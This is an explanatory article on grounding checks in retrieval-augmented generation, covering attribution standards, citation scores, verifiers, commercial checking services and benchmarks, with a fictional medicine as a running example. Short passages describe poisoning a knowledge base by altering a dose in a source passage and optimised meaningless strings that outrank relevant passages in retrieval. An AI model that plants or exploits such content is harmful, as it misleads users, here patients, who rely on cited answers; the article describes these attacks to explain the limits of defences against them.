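# Grounding checks in retrieval-augmented generation: what they verify, and why they miss false sources and omissions

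## Retrieval-augmented generation and the place of the grounding check

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model. Software first searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, and the model then writes an answer from those passages, usually with citations. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, named the method when they connected a text-writing model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. They wanted to address some weaknesses of models that rely only on what they learned in training. Such a model stores its knowledge in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so its knowledge is hard to update and its statements are hard to trace to a source. It also produces "hallucinations", which are fluent but unfounded statements.

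A grounding check tests an answer by comparing its claims with the retrieved passages. A claim is a single statement that a reader could check, and it is grounded if the passages support it, whether or not the passages are true. The model that writes the answer is the generator, and the model that makes the comparison is the verifier.

### From documents to answer

Suppose a hospital has put its drug leaflets into a RAG system, and a patient asks how an adult should take medicine M. (M does not exist.) Among the thousands of passages in the system, three matter:

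- P1: The adult dose of M is 10 mg a day.
- P2: People with kidney disease must not take M.
- P3: Take M with food.

The system searches a collection of documents called its knowledge base, which may be a company archive, a library of medical guidelines or the open web. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages, because a whole document can cover too many subjects to match any one question well. Lewis and colleagues cut the Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words each. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) suggests passages of 300 to 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with neighbouring passages overlapping by 10 to 15% so that a sentence near a cut keeps some of its context.

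Cutting a document into passages can separate information that belongs together. In *A Failure Taxonomy for Source-Grounded Question Answering* (2026), the research organisation TAIRC cites a case from a study by Kin Kwan Leung and colleagues. A document explained why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, but the cut left the country's name in one passage and a key sentence about "the country" in another, which made the explanation harder to find. In M's leaflet, a bad cut could separate the dose from the word "adult".

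Next, an embedding model turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map with very many dimensions. Training has taught the embedding model to place texts with similar meanings close together. When the patient's question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the retriever looks for the passages nearest to it. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector p it is

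sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖),

the cosine of the angle between them. It reaches 1 when the two vectors point the same way and is 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever sorts the passages by this number and keeps the top few. Many systems add an older kind of search that counts shared words, which helps with names and exact codes, and then a re-ranker, a slower and more accurate model that puts the candidates in a better order. Van Duijn and colleagues advise re-ranking about a hundred candidates and passing six to twelve of them on.

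The software then combines the question, the chosen passages and some instructions into a prompt, the text that the generator receives. The instructions include a policy, stated or implied, on what to do when a passage conflicts with what the model learned in training. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two such policies. Its strict prompt told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even where they appeared mistaken, while its soft prompt allowed the model's own knowledge to override them. A hospital has good reason to prefer a strict policy if it wants its assistant to follow the current leaflet rather than a web page from the training data that the model may recall imperfectly.

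The generator writes its answer from this prompt. A good answer for M would be: "Adults take 10 mg of M a day [P1]. People with kidney disease must not take it [P2]. Take it with food [P3]." It makes three claims, each with a citation to the passage that supports it.

Lewis and colleagues measured how closely a RAG model's answers follow its knowledge base. They listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the same model who held each post, once with the 2016 Wikipedia as its knowledge base and once with the 2018 edition. With the matching edition, the model was right 70% of the time for the 2016 leaders and 68% for the 2018 leaders. With the wrong edition, its accuracy fell to 12% or less. An operator can therefore update the system by replacing documents, without retraining, which is a large part of RAG's appeal. Whoever controls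 the documents also has a good deal of control over the answers.

Newer systems often search more than once. In agentic RAG, as van Duijn and colleagues call it, the language model writes its own search queries, reads the results and searches again if they seem inadequate. The grounding check has the same place in both designs because it needs an answer and a set of passages, however many searches it took to gather the passages.

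### What the check was built for

Retrieval makes a generator less likely to invent facts. In 2020, Lewis and colleagues had people compare 452 pairs of quiz questions, with one question in each pair written by their RAG system and the other by a similar model without retrieval. The evaluators judged the RAG question more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other in 7.1%. But even with the right passages, a generator can still add claims that none of them contain. RAGTruth, a 2024 dataset by Cheng Niu and colleagues, consists of nearly 18,000 answers from RAG systems in which annotators marked by hand where the answer added to the passages or contradicted them.

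Models can also invent citations. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) gave two models 200 medical questions, with 16 retrieved passages per question, and had medical experts examine the answers. Of the references GPT-4o cited, 11.1% matched none of the passages it had received, compared with 34.5% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers checked some of these unmatched references by hand and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed. Both models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems, but grounding checks target this kind of error.

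The companies that sell such checks describe them in these terms. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a check meant to keep responses based on the customer's source material, which reduces the risk of "non-factual or fabricated outputs". AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that takes a source text, the user's query and the response, and counts any new information in the response as ungrounded. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* gives an example with two short texts about the film *Titanic*. The sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no supporting citation because the texts do not support the whole sentence, even though Winslet was in the film.

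All of these checks compare one text with another, without checking either against another source such as a film database or a pharmacist. Google Cloud's documentation calls the reference texts "facts", but the term covers any text the customer supplies.

A check can run before or after the user sees the answer. Google Cloud says its check takes less than half a second, which is fast enough for a chatbot to test every reply and filter out those that probably contain hallucinated claims. In September 2024, Microsoft announced a feature that also corrects hallucinations before users see them. AWS lets the operator either block a low-scoring response or only record the score. Checking an answer before the user sees it is harder when the system streams it, showing the text as it is generated. AWS warns that with streaming, its companion test for relevance to the query may mark a response as irrelevant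 only after the user has received all of it.

Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* describes a button that, in 2024, let users check an answer after it was displayed. Pressing it added coloured highlights to the answer, with green marking text for which Google Search had found similar content. This was looser than a strict grounding check because it ran a new search, and the page it linked to was not necessarily one that the Gemini app had used.

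### Relevance and truth in retrieval

Nothing in the search step removes false passages before the generator sees them. The similarity score compares a passage with the question, so a false statement about the dose of M can score as high as a true one. Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, observe that most RAG systems treat whatever they retrieve as reliable.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well retrieval models tell true statements from false ones. Each test item had an opening text and four possible continuations, one true and three made false by a small change. The researchers instructed the retrievers to find the factually correct continuation and counted the one with the highest similarity to the opening as their choice. The retrievers typically chose correctly 25 to 35% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The general language models from which developers had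 built these retrievers scored 60 to 70%. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since a language model's choice was the continuation to which it assigned the highest probability, not the most similar one, but the retrievers were close to chance regardless of the comparison.

A follow-up experiment suggests that this happened because the retriever and re-ranker relied mostly on how closely a continuation resembled the opening. GPT-4.1 reworded the true continuations to resemble the opening less while keeping their meaning. Accuracy then dropped to around 30% on items that the retriever and re-ranker had previously got right.

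Embedding models are particularly weak with numbers, including doses. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and paired each with two answers that differed only in the figure, for instance a 20% stake and a 5% stake. Thirteen embedding models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. For two-digit whole numbers, like those in M's leaflet, the average was 52.5%. The best models did considerably better on some formats, reaching 74% on decimals like 0.8.

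The patient's question, "How should an adult take M?", is harder still because it contains no number. Nothing in it would lead even an embedding model with perfect arithmetic to rank a passage with 10 mg above the same passage with 40 mg.

A passage can score high on similarity without meaning anything. *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) used optimisation to build meaningless strings whose vectors lay as close as possible to a given question's. Across five retrievers and seven datasets, these strings frequently scored higher than the best relevant passage the retriever had found, and often ranked first in the whole collection. Such strings are unlikely to occur by accident, because finding them takes a deliberate search, but they show how little the score depends on what a passage says.

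With ordinary documents, the more common problem is that the retrieved text is on the right topic but does not help answer the question. *Factuality and Transparency Are All RAG Needs! Self-Explaining Contrastive Evidence Re-ranking* (2025) attributes this to systems that do not distinguish similarity of topic from adequacy as evidence, and proposes a re-ranker trained to do so. Medical experts working with Kim and colleagues found that only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained a fact the answer needed, and that for 31% of the questions none did.

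Better retrieval would bring the generator more useful passages, but whether those passages were true would still depend on the documents. Lewis and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that Wikipedia, or any other outside source, "will probably never be entirely factual". Zhou and colleagues conclude that "a model can be well grounded and still be wrong".

### Three faulty answers about medicine M

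The good answer to the patient's question gives the dose, the kidney warning and the advice about food. Each answer in the table fails in a different way, and any of them could hurt someone.

| Answer | Passages in the prompt | What the generator writes | Does the check flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | P1 (10 mg), P2, P3 | 20 mg a day; not with kidney disease; take with food | Yes |
| Altered source | P1 changed to 40 mg, P2, P3 | 40 mg a day; not with kidney disease; take with food | No |
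| Missing warning | P1 (10 mg), P2, P3 | 10 mg a day; take with food | No |

In the wrong-dose answer, the generator made up a figure, which is the problem the check was designed to catch. The altered-source answer repeats its passages correctly, but somebody has changed P1, either by mistake or on purpose (deliberate tampering is called poisoning). The missing-warning answer contains only true statements, but its omission makes it dangerous for a patient with kidney disease. The last column assumes a verifier that makes no mistakes. Real verifiers do make mistakes, so even the 20 mg answer sometimes passes the check.

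## What it means for a source to support a claim

Judging whether a grounding check works requires a standard for support. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed one, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Under AIS, a source supports a claim if a reader of the source would agree with the sentence "According to this source, [claim]." P1 gives the adult dose of medicine M as 10 mg a day, so it supports the claim that the dose is 10 mg a day but not the claim that it is 20 mg.

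### The "according to" test

In the formal definition, a system produces a sentence s along with P, one or more pieces of a collection of documents. The sentence is attributable to P if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The definition also fixes the time at which the hearer interprets the sentence, because the truth of a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on the date.

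Many sentences in an answer make sense only in context. For instance, "Take it with food" does not name the medicine. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply the test to a paraphrase that stands on its own, such as "Patients should take M with food". A sentence whose meaning is unclear even in context fails without being checked against the source.

Their annotators worked in the same order. They first judged whether they understood the system's output without seeing the source, since the source might have led them to fill in gaps. They then read the source and accepted the output only if the source supported all of it. They rejected an output for misleading wording, missing context or even a slightly changed detail. Five annotators judged each output, because readers differ in what they already know and which inferences they accept.

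AIS does not test whether the source is right. Rashkin and colleagues left source quality and output relevance to other measures.

### Entailment as a substitute for the reader

Human annotators are too slow and expensive to judge every answer, so automatic checks test for entailment instead. A passage entails a claim if a reader who accepts the passage should also accept the claim. Models trained for this task, called natural language inference (NLI), take a premise and a hypothesis and usually classify the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A grounding check accepts only entailment. P1, P2 and P3 neither contradict nor support the claim that M is cheap, so the claim is ungrounded.

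Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) built the ALCE benchmark on this substitution in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. They write the NLI model as a function φ(premise, hypothesis), which is 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. The function is only a proxy for the reader in the AIS test, and its scores are only as accurate as the model.

### Groundedness, citation recall and citation precision

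The simplest score is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support:

groundedness = (claims the passages support) / (all claims in the answer).

ALCE also takes account of which passages the answer cites. Suppose an answer has n statements, and statement sᵢ cites the set of passages Cᵢ. The citation recall of sᵢ is 1 if it has at least one citation and

φ(all passages in Cᵢ joined together, sᵢ) = 1.

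Otherwise it is 0. The citation recall of the answer is the average over its n statements.

Citation precision is meant to detect superfluous citations. A cited passage c counts as irrelevant to sᵢ if both of these conditions hold:

- φ(c, sᵢ) = 0, so c does not support the statement alone;
- φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1, so the other citations support the statement without c.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. An answer's citation precision is the average score of its citations.

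Here is an answer about M on which the three scores differ:

| Statement | Do P1, P2 and P3 support it? | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults take 20 mg of M a day [P1]. | No | 0 | 0 |
| People with kidney disease must not take it [P2]. | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Take it with food. | Yes | 0 | No citation to score |
| **Whole answer** | **2/3** | **1/3** | **1/2** |

The advice about food is grounded because P3 supports it, but it has no citation, so it lowers citation recall. If the second statement cited P3 as well as P2, citation recall would stay the same, but citation precision would drop to 1/3 because P3 adds no support for the kidney warning.

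The precision formula does not penalise two passages that each support the same statement. Gao and colleagues chose this because readers may welcome several sources for claims such as medical advice. They acknowledge that the formula handles partial support badly. Suppose "Adults take 10 mg of M a day with food" cites both P1 and a summary that contains the dose and the advice about food. The formula counts P1 as irrelevant, even though P1 supports half of the sentence.

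The scores also depend on how the answer is divided. ALCE generally treats each sentence as one statement. So does a similar score called AutoAIS, which *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) defines as the percentage of sentences that their citations support. Scored this way, "Adults take 20 mg of M a day with food" fails because the source doesn't support the dose. If the sentence is split into one claim about the dose and another about taking M with food, the second claim passes.

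### How support differs from truth, relevance and completeness

Research on automatic summaries had already separated support from truth. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called a summary faithful if the document supported everything in it, and factual if what it stated was true. (A "faithful citation" is something else: a citation to a passage that the model actually used, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, distinguish from a citation that is merely correct.)

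In one of their examples, a BBC article described how Zac Goldsmith became the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and the journalist's one-sentence summary gave the year of the election as 2016. The year was correct but ungrounded, because the article did not contain it. Annotators found unsupported material in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries of 500 articles.

The four summarisation systems in the study had similar rates, from 73.1% to 79.3%. The researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were true, but over 90% of the information that the systems added from outside the article was false. A lack of support was therefore a strong sign of error in the systems' summaries. The researchers argued that true additions should be acceptable if they improve a summary, but a strict grounding check flags those too.

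The altered-source answer about M gives a false dose, 40 mg, but it is still grounded because it passes the "according to" test. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) warned of this problem in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, which presents GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs its answers with word-for-word quotations from web pages. They wrote that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

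On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, human raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to be both plausible replies and supported by the quotation. When raters judged the same answers without the quotations, but with lists of correct and incorrect answers, they found only 22.2% both truthful and informative. The gap does not measure how many web pages were false, because GopherCite took some accurate quotations out of context.

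Entailment scores also track faithfulness more closely than factuality. Maynez and colleagues compared an NLI model's scores with human judgements of summaries. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.431 for faithfulness and 0.264 for factuality. The model dates from 2020 and was trained on pairs of sentences rather than whole articles, so newer verifiers should do better on faithfulness. But even a better verifier cannot detect an error that the source and the answer share.

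An answer can also be grounded without answering the question. When someone asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered, "Because strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside." It had found a web page with almost exactly those words, so the raters marked the answer as supported. They also marked it as an implausible reply because it only repeats the question.

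Groundedness, citation recall and citation precision do not measure completeness. The answer about M that leaves out the warning scores 1 on all three, because everything left in it is correct and properly cited. The name "citation recall" can mislead, since recall in information retrieval normally means the share of the wanted items that a search found. Citation recall counts only the statements the answer makes, so a missing statement cannot lower it.

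In Gao and colleagues' experiments, better citations did not make answers more complete. For one set of ambiguous questions, each with several correct short answers, they had ChatGPT write four responses per question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. Average citation recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%, but the average share of the correct short answers that a response included barely changed, going from 40.4% to 40.2%.

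They also tried copying the first two sentences of the top passage and citing that passage. This earned almost perfect citation scores but covered few of the required answers. A system asked about M could answer every question with "The adult dose of M is 10 mg a day [P1]" and still get a full citation score.

### Overstatement

Suppose M's leaflet stated that the medicine may reduce joint pain, and the answer stated that it reduces joint pain. The citation is real and on the right subject, but the claim fails the AIS standard because it presents as certain what the leaflet presents only as possible.

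Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, studied this kind of error with a benchmark called ForceBench. By the force of a claim they mean how much it commits the speaker to, and they require that it not exceed the force of the evidence. They distinguish five ways in which a claim can go too far:

| What changes | Wording the passage supports | Overstated wording |
|---|---|---|
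| Relation | Sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with a risk of disorders in the child | It results in that risk |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to a plague in 1361–1362 | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | A trial result holds for children with a type of seizure | It holds for patients generally |
| Time | New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019 | It has nine casinos now |
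| Number | Ebola's reproduction number is typically about 1.5 to 2.0 | It is 2.0 |

Each of the 198 test items consists of a passage and two such claims. A good verifier should satisfy

score(passage, supported claim) > score(passage, overstated claim).

A tie counts as a failure, because it gives a system no reason to prefer the accurate wording. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested four language models as verifiers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With an ordinary prompt asking whether the passage supported the claim, the models failed on 47.2% of the comparisons. Counting the words shared by the claim and the passage failed on only 32.8%. This may be partly because the models had to choose from a few labels, which makes ties likely, while word counts vary more finely.

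The models did much better when the researchers asked whether the passage justified the claim at its full strength. The failure rate fell to 24.5%, whether or not the prompt listed the five kinds of overstatement. With a control prompt that gave irrelevant criteria, such as clarity of writing, the rate was 50.9%. The models could often recognise an overstatement when told to look for it, which suggests that many ordinary checks define support too loosely. These percentages do not measure how common overstatement is in real answers, because the researchers chose passages from which overstatements were easy to construct.

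### Combining passages and doing arithmetic

Some claims need more than one passage. Suppose the hospital's glossary contains the sentence "Nephritis is a disease of the kidneys". Together with P2, it supports the claim that people with nephritis must not take M, though neither passage is enough alone for a reader who does not know the word "nephritis". Rashkin and colleagues allow for this by letting P contain several pieces of text, and ALCE by joining the cited passages before it applies the NLI model. ALCE then counts both citations as precise, since removing either one would leave the claim unsupported. A check that compared the claim with one passage at a time would wrongly reject it.

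Other claims would need a great many passages to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Unless a document states this directly, supporting it would require listing the occupations of every president.

The AIS definition also allows arithmetic. If a source gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968, it supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. In a harder example from Rashkin and colleagues, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the figures all refer to the cinema versions.

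A simple calculation about M can depend on a similar unstated assumption. Ten milligrams a day makes 70 mg a week only if the patient takes the medicine every day. P1 supports that assumption because it gives a daily dose with no exceptions. If another part of the leaflet included an instruction to skip Sundays, the weekly total would be wrong.

### Quotations out of context

On the TruthfulQA test, GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" and quoted a page about the company's advertising slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported, though their comments suggest they knew the claims were not literally true.

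Under the stricter AIS instructions, both answers should fail, because each leaves out context that changes its meaning. According to the page, "it gives you wings" is a slogan, and according to the summary, the firemen are part of a story. Menick and colleagues also point out that a system required to quote a source is at a disadvantage with such questions. It may find no page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, and so have nothing to quote for the true answer.

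Cutting documents into passages can also remove context. For example, M's leaflet might list "Taking M on an empty stomach is fine" under the heading "Common mistakes". If the cut falls just after the heading, the passage with this item supports the advice that the leaflet warns against. A verifier given only that passage should accept the claim, but one given the whole leaflet should reject it, so the verdict depends on how much of the document counts as the source.

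### What citations do to readers' trust

A citation doesn't show that anyone has compared the claim with its source, though a reader may assume it does. The source may not even exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten commercial models and research agents and found that 3 to 13% had probably never existed. A page that does exist may still not support the claim.

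In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. Each of 303 participants asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Some of those shown citations got the top Google results for the finished answer, and the rest got links chosen at random from those for other participants' questions.

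Answers without citations had an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for one citation and 8.17 for five. The researchers report that citations increased trust even when they were random. In their statistical model, which adjusts for participants' age, education and other characteristics, having citations raised the rating by 0.394 points, and their being random lowered it by 0.268. Random citations therefore rated only about 0.13 points higher than none, a small difference given that each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09. Participants who saw citations checked them for just 9.8% of answers, by moving the mouse over the number to reveal the address. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

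*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence from an experiment with 4,927 people representative of the US adult population. Participants read AI-generated answers collected from Google on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding reference links made participants trust the answers more and be more willing to share them. The increase was the same when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid.

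Sources can also make people more careful. In an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), participants relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources. This finding is compatible with Li and Aral's, because they asked people how much they trusted what they had read, while this experiment measured reliance on wrong answers.

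## How a grounding check is carried out and how often it errs

In a typical grounding check, software splits the answer into claims, gathers evidence for each one and uses a verifier to check whether the evidence supports it. It then combines the verdicts into a score and compares that with a threshold. Depending on the result, it lets the answer through, blocks it, corrects it or flags the doubtful parts. Any of these steps can introduce errors.

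### From claims to a decision

The usual way of splitting answers comes from FActScore (Sewon Min and colleagues, 2023), which breaks a text into "atomic" claims, each containing a single fact, and calculates the share that a reference source supports. The same kind of splitting works for RAG, although *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) associates FActScore with tests of answers that models write without documents.

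A language model can split an answer into claims. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 split 26 answers about research papers into 466 claims. The answers from an ordinary RAG system averaged 11.5 claims each. Google Cloud's service uses a simpler method, counting each sentence as one claim and skipping sentences with no fact to check, such as "Here is what I found".

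Next, the software selects the evidence to give the verifier. Supplying only the passages that a claim cites tests the citations, while supplying everything the generator received tests groundedness. The software can also present the evidence whole or one piece at a time. Single pieces are easier for a small verifier to handle, but splitting the evidence can separate facts that belong together.

Several kinds of model can serve as the verifier. Entailment models are small and take little compute to run. Trained fact-checkers such as MiniCheck are also fairly small, but are trained specifically to compare claims with documents. A general language model can also be prompted to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. In 2026, several companies also released "decision models", which *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes as answering a question with a probability instead of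 generating text.

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) compared several verifiers on the same sentences from three datasets. The scores below are AUC, the probability that a verifier rates a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect verifier would score 1.

| Verifier | RAGTruth (mixed RAG tasks) | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | RAGBench (short answers) |
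|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore (trained fact-checker) | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck (trained fact-checker) | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The judge did best on all three, but on RAGTruth it needed about 28 times as much computation per sentence as MiniCheck. It had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so a stronger judge may do better. MiniCheck scored 0.831 on RAGTruth when it read all the evidence at once and 0.792 when it read one piece at a time.

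The simplest way to combine the verdicts on individual claims is to calculate the share of claims that are supported. This can hide a serious error, since an answer with nine supported claims and one wrong dose is 90% grounded. The alternative is to judge an answer by its worst claim. Bouke tested this with a different detector, which measures how much less probable a sentence becomes without the retrieved passages in the prompt. Judging RAGTruth answers by their lowest sentence score instead of their average sentence score raised the AUC for finding faulty answers from 0.736 to 0.814.

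The operator then sets a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more unsupported claims but also rejects more sound ones, and the right balance depends on what happens to rejected claims. Blocking the whole answer is the safest response to a dangerous error but discards everything else in it. Correcting the answer keeps more of it, but a repair can also remove good content, so *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats retention as something to measure alongside grounding. Flagging leaves the decision to a person. Bouke recommends flagging for his own detector and warns that a silent filter can suppress correct statements and lead users to stop checking.

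### VeriCite, a system with a built-in check

VeriCite, which Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) present in *VeriCite*, checks statements before it writes the final answer. It works in three stages.

In the first stage, the generator drafts an answer with citations. An entailment model named TRUE then tests each statement against the passages it cites, and the software discards any that fail. Suppose the draft about M is "Adults take 20 mg of M a day [P1]. People with kidney disease must not take it [P2]." TRUE should reject the dose and accept the warning.

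In the second stage, the generator processes each retrieved passage separately. If it judges the passage useful, it answers the question from that passage alone, and TRUE tests the result. P1 should now yield the correct dose of 10 mg, and P3 should yield the advice about food. Because each statement comes from a single passage, the software can add the citations itself.

In the third stage, the generator merges the surviving statements, removes repetition and puts them in a sensible order. It is instructed not to change their meaning, but VeriCite doesn't rerun the entailment test on the merged answer, so a mistake here would go unnoticed.

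Qian and colleagues measured what the entailment test contributed by removing it from a system that used the small model Llama3-8B to answer 948 ambiguous questions. Without the test, citation F1, which combines citation recall and citation precision, fell from 77.7 to 68.9. The share of expected short answers that the system gave went from 41.63% to 41.59%, so the test improved the citations but had almost no effect on the correctness of the answers.

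They also tried other verifiers on 200 of the questions. Citation F1 was 80.1 with TRUE, 79.2 with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and 73.0 when Llama3-8B checked its own statements. This comparison may favour TRUE, because citation F1 also relies on an entailment model.

On another dataset, ELI5, where people ask for explanations, VeriCite had better citations than every alternative. However, its answers contained fewer of the expected claims than those of ordinary RAG with all five generators tested (10.6% against 12.8% with Llama3-8B, for example). Discarding statements may be part of the reason.

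### What the commercial services test

The grounding checks that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell differ in their inputs and outputs.

| Service | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock contextual grounding check | Source (up to 100,000 characters), user's query (1,000) and response (5,000) | One score for grounding and one for relevance |
| Google check grounding API | Up to 200 source texts of 10,000 characters each, and an answer of up to 4,096 words and full stops | A support score from 0 to 1, with citations for supported sentences |
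| Microsoft groundedness detection | Source texts, the answer and, for question answering, an optional query | A verdict of grounded or ungrounded, with optional explanations and corrections |

AWS says it tests whether a response is accurate "based on the source" and relevant to the query. In its example, the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan, and the user asks for Japan's. "The capital of Japan is London" should get a low grounding score, and "The capital of UK is London" should get a low relevance score. The customer sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99.

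AWS offers two versions of the check. The default, Classic, lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. It might penalise an answer that converts M's 10 mg a day into 70 mg a week. The Standard version allows for reasoning and conversation. The same response can get different scores from the two versions, so AWS tells customers to test their thresholds on their own data before switching.

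Google Cloud says its grounding check tests whether the sources wholly entail each sentence. The check gives the answer a support score, which only roughly matches the share of sentences that are grounded. An answer with one correct sentence about *Titanic* and one that wrongly names Brad Pitt scores 0.54. A separate setting, 0.6 by default, determines how confident the service must be before it cites a source for a sentence.

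Microsoft says its grounding check detects where an answer departs from the source material. Customers can choose settings for medical or general text and for summaries or question answering. The fast mode returns only a verdict, while the slower one explains what is wrong. If a patient is named Jane in the source but Kevin in the summary, the optional correction feature changes Kevin to Jane. In 2024, Microsoft limited the source texts to 55,000 characters in total and the answer and query to 7,500.

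Microsoft's verifier is an entailment model. When Microsoft introduced it in 2024, the company argued that simply asking a language model whether an answer was grounded missed too many ungrounded claims. Bouke's results suggest the opposite, but he tested a standard entailment model rather than Microsoft's, and language models had improved by then. The three companies' guides to these services give no error rates, so public benchmarks give customers a better idea of what to expect.

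### Accuracy on public benchmarks

LLM-AggreFact combines eleven datasets in which people marked whether a document supported a claim. Its test set contains 29,320 claims. The leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines with the equivalent of

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected).

A verifier that accepted every claim would score 50%, however few of the claims were unsupported.

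In November 2026, the best published average was 79.5%, from a decision model named nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, matched that score by combining the verdicts of three models. Their company sells the kind of checking they tested, but they finalized the system before running it on the test set and released its verdict on every claim. Progress has been slow, as *HalluGuard* had already listed the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B at 77.6% in October 2025. Results were similar on an older benchmark, AttributionBench, where a specially trained GPT-3.5 reached about 80% F1 in 2024 at judging whether citations supported claims.

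The average hides large differences between datasets. GauntletScore and the six best published systems scored 87 to 90.5% on RAGTruth, but only 59 to 61% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions. Because such different systems all scored near 60%, the low scores may be partly due to the labels or to context missing from the documents, not just to the verifiers.

Accuracy also depends on the type of task. *SIRIN* (2026) tested small models trained to detect unsupported content in RAGTruth. Their AUC was 0.80 to 0.82 for question answering but only 0.62 to 0.63 for summaries. Classifiers that used a language model's internal activity as it processed the same answers did better, with an AUC of 0.88 for question answering and 0.83 for summaries. These classifiers need access to a model's internals, but it doesn't have to be the model that generated the answers.

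Errors planted on purpose are a poor test of a grounding check. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on HaluEval, a dataset of false answers that a language model wrote on request. It reached an F1 of 99.6%, where F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right. Detectors trained the same way reached only 66 to 69% on errors that models had made naturally, in RAGTruth and in Chen and colleagues' new dataset TRIVIA+. An operator who tests a check by changing a few doses by hand may therefore greatly overestimate its accuracy.

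Other benchmarks measure how often generators make unsupported claims, rather than how well verifiers catch them. One is FACTS Grounding, now part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which also tests models on search, images and what they know without documents. Another, from the company Vectara, tests models on summarising texts they are given. Its results suggest that newer generators still need the check. Hobbs and Hinson cite its figures for October 2026, when hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The rate for GPT-4.1, from April 2025, was 5.6%.

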